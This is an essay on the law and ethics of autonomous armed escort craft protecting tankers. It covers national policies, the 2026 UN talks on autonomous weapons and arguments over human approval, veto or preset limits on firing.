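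These findings don't show that any weapon is unsafe. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memo that lacks the force of a formal instruction. Ten is also a small sample of the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had counted by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. But reviewers of an autonomous escort would have to check that it was consistent with a plan that was nearly half unfinished, and the office helping them doesn't expect to fill its empty posts. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations but hadn't acted on them by 22 October.

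### British, French and Chinese policy

Britain's policy is close to the American one. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 Ministry of Defence policy paper, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can exercise control by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. A British escort could therefore fire without a person approving each attack, inside a zone an officer had defined. Britain opposes weapons that lack meaningful human involvement throughout their life, including design, testing and use.

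France's position rests largely on a 2021 opinion by its defence ministry's ethics committee. The committee rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons, by which it meant weapons that can change their own operating rules and act without a commander's assessment of the situation. It accepted weapons that identify and engage targets within limits that commanders set. On this view, a French escort could fire automatically at explosive boats near a tanker, but its software couldn't add fishing boats to its target list on its own.

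China proposes a ban that would cover very few weapons. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon:

- it is lethal
- no human intervenes at any point in its task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills indiscriminately
- it can learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect

If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, an escort that its owner can switch off would be acceptable however little its supervisor did. Jamming might stop the owner from switching it off for a few minutes, which would meet the third condition, but the escort would still be acceptable if it aimed only at particular kinds of boat.

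### The UN talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons with indiscriminate or excessively cruel effects. A group of government experts spent three years drafting "elements" that a future agreement on autonomous weapons could contain. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a later meeting (United Nations transcript, 2026). The Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries had agreed on the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

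Agreement had been in doubt that day because of American and Russian opposition, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*. The two delegations then spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors, according to a Washington Post investigation that IANS summarises. They removed a provision that would have required humans to review targets identified by AI before an attack, as well as requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable and that their users take ethics into account. They also cut references to the design and development of weapons, along with explainability and traceability, which help investigators find out why a system chose a target. The final text still describes human control and judgment as necessary for complying with the law.

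Much of what the American diplomats reportedly removed resembles the 2023 US directive, which has its own provisions on reliability, traceability and software that operators can understand. The United States may not want to be bound internationally to rules it can now change or waive by itself. It may also have expected the revised directive to drop some of these rules. The removed requirement for human review is an exception, because the directive never contained a general version of it.

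In November the convention's members met in Geneva to decide what to do with the text. Support for going further was broad. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Midway through the Geneva conference, 98 countries backed a legally binding agreement (Stop Killer Robots, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

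The convention normally works by consensus, so a few countries can block what most want. Peru's Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, ending in a "draft protocol". A protocol would bind the countries that joined it. A group of seven countries had wanted to finish in 2027. The conference decided that governments should draw up an instrument by 2028 but didn't settle whether it would be binding, so the result could be a treaty or a set of recommendations.

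### What would the UN text require of an escort?

An escort that fires only with human approval might not count as an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft whose final wording may differ, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Because of the word "can", this definition might still cover a craft with an automatic mode that its owner never uses.

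An escort with such a mode would need enough human control and judgment to obey the law of war. Someone would have to be able to distinguish fishing boats from attackers, hold fire when civilian harm would be excessive, and cancel an attack that turned out to be a mistake. A commander might do this by setting tight limits, such as letting the escort fire only at uncrewed boats in an area closed to other traffic. It would be very hard with an escort that fires at any fast boat in the Strait of Hormuz.

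The removed provision on human review would have settled more because, read strictly, it would have required a person to look at each boat the software had labelled an attacker, which is close to human approval. A supervisor would usually have time to do that for one boat. But depending on what counts as AI, the provision might also have covered automatic guns that shoot down missiles, and no review is possible five seconds before impact. The negotiators could have exempted missiles and drones and kept the rule for boats and aircraft with people aboard.

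The deletion of design and development also matters for a craft like Pulling Guard, because engineers will make some of the most important choices years before its first voyage, such as what the supervisor sees and what the craft does when its link fails. Under the September text, a government would have to answer for these choices only through how it used the craft. The Red Cross wants any treaty to go further and ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly (ICRC, 2026).

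The text would add least to the rules for escorts that protect ships from pirates. The negotiators narrowed its legal basis from international law in general to the law of war, which doesn't apply to ordinary piracy. If an escort fired automatically at a skiff off Somalia in peacetime, the text would add nothing to the stricter limits on law enforcement at sea, which would still apply.

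## How much human control should remain?

A navy with armed escorts could require human approval for every engagement. It could let the craft fire automatically at incoming weapons while a person supervises and can veto, or let the craft fire within preset limits when contact is lost or there is no time to consult a person. Campaigners want a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control. Supporters of that treaty could still favour requiring approval or a veto for the weapons it would allow.

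### Who holds each position?

Supporters of approval for every engagement want a person to judge each boat before anyone fires at it. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, told Responsible Statecraft, "I don't have a problem with remote-controlled weapons", but said he dislikes "the idea of a machine making a life-or-death decision". Pulling Guard, as described, is close to this position. The US Navy took the same position in a budget document about an uncrewed missile ship. EurAsian Times' *'Mission 6D'* quotes the document as ruling out any engagement "without the deliberate action of a remote, off-hull human operator".

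The best reason to require human approval before a weapon fires is that a person can notice something nobody thought to put in the rules, such as a man waving his shirt because his throttle has jammed. In a 2012 passage that Devitt quotes, Peter Asaro of Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaigners, says the person deciding needs "sufficient time to be deliberative", along with training, good information and accountability. A supervisor with eight seconds to decide would not meet that standard, even if the weapon couldn't fire without their approval.

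Kris Osborn, who runs the Center for Military Modernization, argues for automatic defence against swarms of explosive drones and salvos of hypersonic missiles because "There just simply is not time." He calls interceptors used this way "non-lethal", presumably because they destroy weapons rather than people. He also says Pentagon doctrine requires a human in the loop for lethal force, but the actual directive is less strict. Colonel Marc Pelini, whom he quotes from 2021, said only that a human must authorise the engagement "at some point", which could mean switching a gun to automatic.

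The Red Cross is closer to Osborn on this than one might expect. In an interview published as Boursorama's *Robots tueurs* (2026), Laurent Gisel, who heads its weapons unit, said he thinks warships' automatic missile defences pose limited risk to civilians when used on the high seas against missiles with a recognisable signature. The most defensible version of the veto position exempts only defence against incoming weapons and requires human approval for everything else.

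Fewer people openly argue for letting a craft fire when it is cut off. Tim McGeehan comes closest in *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 2*, where he writes that commanders who can't rely on data links should "give all subordinates, human and machine, wide latitude to operate". Captains out of contact have long acted on their admiral's general intent, and McGeehan extends that practice to machines. He writes about naval forces in general and doesn't discuss merchant escort. Some people in the industry go further. Andrew Loiselle, who advises the maker of the Venom boat, suggested marking off an area and attacking anything that enters it. The best argument for letting a craft fire when cut off is that otherwise a cheap jammer could disarm every escort in a strait and leave the tankers' crews unprotected.

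Stop Killer Robots wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and to restrict all others, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch campaign alongside it. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Carolyn Horn of Amnesty calls for new law "before these systems become entrenched in military practice". Governments have so far agreed only to keep working on an instrument until 2028.

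The Red Cross also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, but not all automation. Gisel objects that weapons that target people reduce them to data, and that a fighter may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires. Such a ban wouldn't cover an escort that needs approval for every shot, and one that automatically shoots down drones would probably be legal with restrictions.

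### Is the sea an easier place for autonomy?

There are few civilians far from land, and a warship looks and sounds little like a cargo ship. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow and the military ethicist George Lucas therefore expect that if robots can learn to tell lawful from unlawful targets anywhere, it will be at sea. Sparrow and Lucas think this is most likely in submarine warfare, because there are few civilian submarines.

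They also list four cases that would remain hard: a warship that may belong to a neutral country, an enemy ship that may have surrendered, an enemy ship that may be too badly damaged to fight or even to signal surrender, and a merchant ship that may be helping the enemy's war effort. Whether a merchant ship is helping depends heavily on context.

An escort would face these problems with small boats every day. In a war, men in a speedboat might surrender by cutting the engine and raising their hands, and the software would have to recognise this from a moving camera. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that warships might one day carry a beacon that signals their surrender to autonomous weapons, but a skiff is unlikely to have one. Georgia Haines, a Red Cross legal adviser, doubts that machines can read such "contextual signals" as a person does, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer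 robots'* (2026).

Sparrow and Lucas consider letting autonomous craft attack only vessels that are themselves firing. This rule would suit an escort better than the offensive missions they have in mind, since an escort doesn't need to hunt for targets. It would let the craft stop a gunboat shooting at a tanker while sparing nearby fishermen. But it would not let them stop an explosive boat, which never fires a shot before it hits the hull, and explosive boats are the main threat Pulling Guard is meant to stop.

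The claim that targets at sea are objects is also weakened by the presence of people aboard them. Sparrow and Lucas point out that an attacker can seldom target some of the people on a vessel without endangering everyone. On land, a soldier can sometimes shoot a gunman and spare the person beside him, but a missile fired at a skiff kills whoever is in it. The open-sea argument is therefore much stronger for a submarine in mid-ocean than for a speedboat in the crowded Strait of Hormuz.

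Autonomous escorts could also deter the shipping they are meant to protect. Sparrow and Lucas argue that ships may avoid waters where autonomous weapons operate, even if an accidental attack is very unlikely. Drifting mines have a similar effect, which is partly why the law restricts them. In the Gulf, a fairly small number of attacks already keeps shipowners away, so one mistaken missile strike on a merchant ship could undo much of what the escorts had achieved.

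CAPTOR, an American mine in use since 1979, automatically launches a torpedo when it detects an enemy submarine, and it has caused no great outcry. But it stays in one place, threatens only submarines and, as of 2016, had killed no civilians. An escort armed with missiles, by contrast, would travel through shipping traffic.

### Does defence justify more autonomy than attack?

There is a reasonable moral case for treating defensive weapons differently, because they don't search for targets and people who stay away from them are safe. Gisel is particularly worried about offensive weapons that do search for targets, such as drones that look for an enemy radar and may find one on a building that civilians also use.

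This works for a missile because a missile heading for a ship is already an attack, but someone has to decide whether an approaching boat is attacking. People can study a naval base for weeks before a planned strike, so the strike can leave less to the software than defending a tanker does. The better distinction is between targets that are plainly weapons and targets that might be something else.

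An escort's danger zone also moves with it. If its weapon covers everything within half a nautical mile of a tanker doing 14 knots, the zone sweeps across about 14 square nautical miles every hour. Fishermen stopped at their nets can end up inside it, and the software will register them as approaching the tanker at 14 knots even though they haven't moved.

### Does the enemy's speed force the choice?

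Osborn's argument is correct for hypersonic missiles, but a small escort has almost no chance of stopping those anyway. The argument is much weaker for boats. A boat travelling at 40 knots arrives no sooner when software steers it than when a person does, and a supervisor usually has time to judge a single boat.

An enemy could use software to coordinate many boats so that they arrive at once. A navy can partly solve the problem of their numbers with more supervisors, better cameras and earlier warnings. If it can't afford those, it might conclude that automatic fire is cheaper, but it shouldn't claim that the enemy left it no choice.

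Requiring human approval does not ensure control if the software determines how quickly people must decide. In its September 2025 UN Security Council statement, the ICRC warned that the speed and scale of AI recommendations could lead people to rubber-stamp them. An escort that sends its supervisor 40 alarms an hour would have that effect even if the law required a person to consent to each shot.

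Sparrow and Lucas discuss a compromise in which the craft alerts a supervisor for input only when the risk of hitting the wrong target passes a set level. This would save the supervisor a lot of time. But, as they note, the software has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, which may be no easier than identifying the boat. If it misidentifies a disguised boat or an unusual fishing boat and rates the risk of error as low, it won't alert the supervisor.

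### Would more accurate software settle it?

People disagree about how much human control should remain partly because they disagree about what the rules of war are for. Sparrow and Lucas describe two views. In the first, the rules exist mainly to protect people who aren't fighting, so software is good enough if it distinguishes fishermen from attackers as well as a person does. A navy might even have a duty to use software that does this better than a person. In the second, the rules are demands on the human who chooses to kill, so no level of accuracy is enough if nobody makes that choice at the time of the attack.

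Sparrow doubted that software would be able to weigh military gains against deaths in the foreseeable future, whereas Lucas thought it might do this better than people. AI has advanced greatly since they wrote in 2016, which makes Sparrow's doubt harder to sustain as a general claim. Gisel's objection would apply even to a weapon that never made a mistake, so better AI doesn't resolve it.

Fishermen would probably care more about not being shot than about who decided to fire, so accuracy should count for a lot. But navies would have to demonstrate that accuracy. The Red Cross told the Security Council that promoters have always advertised new weapons as more humane, including chemical weapons in the First World War and blinding lasers in the 1980s. This history is a good reason not to rely on a manufacturer's word, though it doesn't show that accurate escorts are impossible.

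### Do uncrewed boats make navies readier to use force?

Economists use the term "moral hazard" for the way insured people take more risks. In *Naval Escalation in an Unmanned Context*, Panter, a former US Navy surface warfare officer, applies it to uncrewed ships. He thinks a navy might send such ships closer to an enemy's coast because no sailors would die if it lost one. The enemy might then think the navy was preparing to attack.

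The other side may take more risks too. In 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone at the Strait of Hormuz, probably believing that destroying an aircraft with no pilot wouldn't change much. President Trump ordered a strike on Iran, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, partly over concerns about proportionality. The United States used cyberattacks instead. *Autonomous and automated weapon systems and traditional dynamics conflict escalation*, published in the Australian defence publication The Forge, treats the episode as evidence that drones lead to escalation.

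The case also supports the opposite conclusion, since the missiles might well have been launched if a pilot had died. In wargames run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, participants retaliated less aggressively when they lost a drone than when they lost a crewed aircraft. Both conclusions can be true, because uncrewed craft may lead to more frequent clashes while making each one less likely to grow into a war.

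We can't infer much from either effect about how readily an escort would shoot at a fishing boat. In that situation, having no crew aboard ought to make navies more patient. The law requires "all feasible precautions" before an attack, and what is feasible depends partly on the danger to the attacker's own people. Sparrow and Lucas reason that an uncrewed craft may therefore have to take more precautions than a crewed one. It might have to expose itself to danger to get a better look at a target, or even wait for a human to authorise each shot.

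They also reply that the craft has military value, so a navy needn't sacrifice it, and that other people may depend on it for protection. The second reply is much stronger for an escort, because the tanker's crew would be relying on the craft.

Supervisors do not automatically become more patient about using force when they have no crew at risk. In September 2026, US forces fired on two Iranian boats to protect an unarmed Saildrone and killed most of the people on the boats. A navy that wants its supervisors to wait longer before firing when no crew is at risk has to tell them in advance that losing an uncrewed boat is acceptable.

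Admirals may have a reason not to disclose when an uncrewed escort would hold fire, since attackers might test one that they expect not to shoot. The National Interest's *The Navy's New Unmanned Fleet Need a Captain on Deck* argues that a cheap, expendable ship is a poor way to show resolve, because risking one "hardly compares to risking a destroyer and her crew". Panter describes a possible response, in which a navy sends a craft that it can't recall, so the enemy must either back down or start shooting. That may deter an enemy government, but fishermen nearby wouldn't know they were in a standoff.

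### Could automatic craft start a fight by themselves?

Suppose that a jammed American escort is allowed to fire at any uncrewed boat within a mile of its tanker, and that an Iranian drone overhead is allowed to fire at anything that attacks an Iranian craft. False navigation signals lead an uncrewed Iranian survey boat towards the tanker. The escort fires a rocket, which hits the boat four seconds later. The drone takes five seconds to locate the launcher and fires a missile, which ten seconds later hits the escort or the 300-metre tanker just ahead of it. The whole exchange takes less than 20 seconds, and a supervisor would need longer than that to judge a single boat.

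The two governments would then have to work out what had happened. Panter explains that the more autonomously a vessel operates, the easier it is to attribute its actions to its programming, and the harder it is to tell whether anyone intended them. Iran might not believe the attack on its survey boat was a mistake. Michael Klare, the security scholar, told Responsible Statecraft that in a crisis "it's harder to keep control over the pace of escalation".

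There is no public record of two sides' automatic craft doing anything like this. In the cases The Forge describes, people made the important decisions. In 2018, for example, Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had come from Syria, then bombed the base it had used. Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli jet, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences until Russia stepped in. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* lists escalation between states as a particular concern, but research on it is still mostly conceptual.

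A small escort would also run out of missiles quickly, so an exchange between machines should be short. The larger danger is what people do next, especially if sailors have died. The simplest safeguard is to forbid automatic retaliation. In the example, the fight would have stopped after one shot if the drone had needed a person's approval to fire back. Allowing automatic retaliation only against uncrewed boats is less reliable, because Panter expects navies to spend years running ships that look uncrewed but sometimes have a few people aboard.

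### Are orders given in advance a form of control?

Devitt's advance control directive, modelled on the ones patients leave for their doctors, would describe the craft and its weaknesses, the conditions it may work in, the missions it may carry out and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also record who answers for each function, what happens to a damaged craft and what the craft must log. For a tanker escort that has lost its link, the central part might read:

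- Fire only at uncrewed boats within one mile of the tanker and on course to hit it.
- Hold fire if any camera shows a person, or if a camera is faulty.
- Fire no more than two missiles, then lock the launcher until contact returns.
- Lock the launcher in any case once the tanker leaves the strait.

The Naval Postgraduate School has drafted orders of this kind for a robot that stops pirates from seizing a merchant ship. The robot travels to the area, finds and tracks the pirates' boats, overtakes them and begins a warning phase. Each task can end in success, failure or an exception, and human controllers can choose the next task themselves or leave it to presets. In related material, the school insists that the humans who are legally answerable must be able to understand the orders. This is a useful test because a commander can understand orders like these but not the millions of numbers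 inside a program that recognises boats.

The medical comparison gives some cause for concern. Devitt acknowledges a large body of evidence that patients' advance directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and people can't foresee every situation. She replies that a machine can be limited to a few functions and will keep to its instructions. But patients' directives failed mostly for lack of foresight, and an escort that keeps to its instructions will apply them in situations their author never imagined. For example, a skiff might be drifting on a collision course with the tanker, its crew asleep under a tarpaulin and hidden from the cameras.

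Devitt also says that commanders are responsible only if they decide freely, know the circumstances and can act on their intentions. A commander who signs a directive after seeing only the manufacturer's best test results hasn't made an informed decision. Nobody has published error rates for small boats in the Gulf, so it is hard to see how a commander could knowingly accept the risk to those boats.

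Writers for Lawfare argue that if a civilian aboard an uncrewed naval vessel can override its preset orders, it becomes less clear how far the remote commander is responsible for what the vessel does. A switch that let a tanker's master lock the escort's launcher would create the same problem. The directive would have to specify when the master may use the switch and who is responsible if the master doesn't use it.

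A directive of this kind gives humans real control over which types of target a craft may attack, where it may attack them and how many shots it may fire, but not over whether a particular shot is right. That gap matters a great deal when the targets are boats, but hardly at all when they are aerial drones, because nearly every aerial object that fits the target description is a weapon. Devitt argues that if a navy can justify an autonomous weapon at all, it should write down the justification and the limits beforehand. This is good advice even for an escort that shoots down only drones.

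### Three targets

The positions differ less in practice than in principle, at least while the link works. The table covers the case where the veto applies only to incoming weapons and a person approves everything else.

| Position | Incoming aerial drone | Uncrewed explosive boat | Crewed boat of unclear purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every engagement | Supervisor approves each shot | Supervisor approves each shot | Supervisor decides |
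| Veto over automatic fire at weapons | Escort fires unless stopped | Escort fires unless stopped | Supervisor decides |
| Preset limits without contact or time | Escort fires, even when jammed | Escort fires, even when jammed | Depends on the limits |
| Ban on targeting people or lacking control | Automatic fire probably legal, with restrictions | Legal if the escort is predictable and controllable | Automatic fire probably illegal |

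Aerial drones are the easiest case to agree on, since only strict supporters of human approval would oppose firing on them automatically. Requiring approval would still work against one drone at a time. If a dozen arrived together, some would get through because of a requirement meant to prevent a mistake that would rarely kill anyone.

Few people object to destroying an explosive boat known to be empty, but they disagree about whether a person or software should make that judgment. Supporters of human approval want a person to check for crew who may be hidden under a tarpaulin. Supporters of a human veto would let the software judge first while a person watches. If the communications link fails, nobody can veto an attack, so the escort should stop firing, whereas an escort with preset limits would continue. A treaty might allow either arrangement, depending on how governments define meaningful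 control.

People disagree most clearly about the crewed boat. Under both approval and the limited veto, the supervisor decides whether to fire, and the escort must hold fire if the supervisor can't be reached. Those who favour preset limits agree with everyone else about this boat if they write "uncrewed boats only" into the orders. If they instead write "anything that comes within half a mile", they accept that the escort will sometimes kill fishermen.

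A treaty could have the same problem as the word "materiel" in the American directive, because a navy could say its software targets the boat and not the people in it. To protect the crews of small boats, the treaty would need to state that attacking an occupied boat counts as attacking the people aboard.

Holding fire is also risky. If the crew are pirates, the tanker's sailors can often lock themselves in a strengthened room and wait for help. But the escort will let through suicide attackers who have jammed the link, or an explosive boat with a convincing dummy at the wheel.
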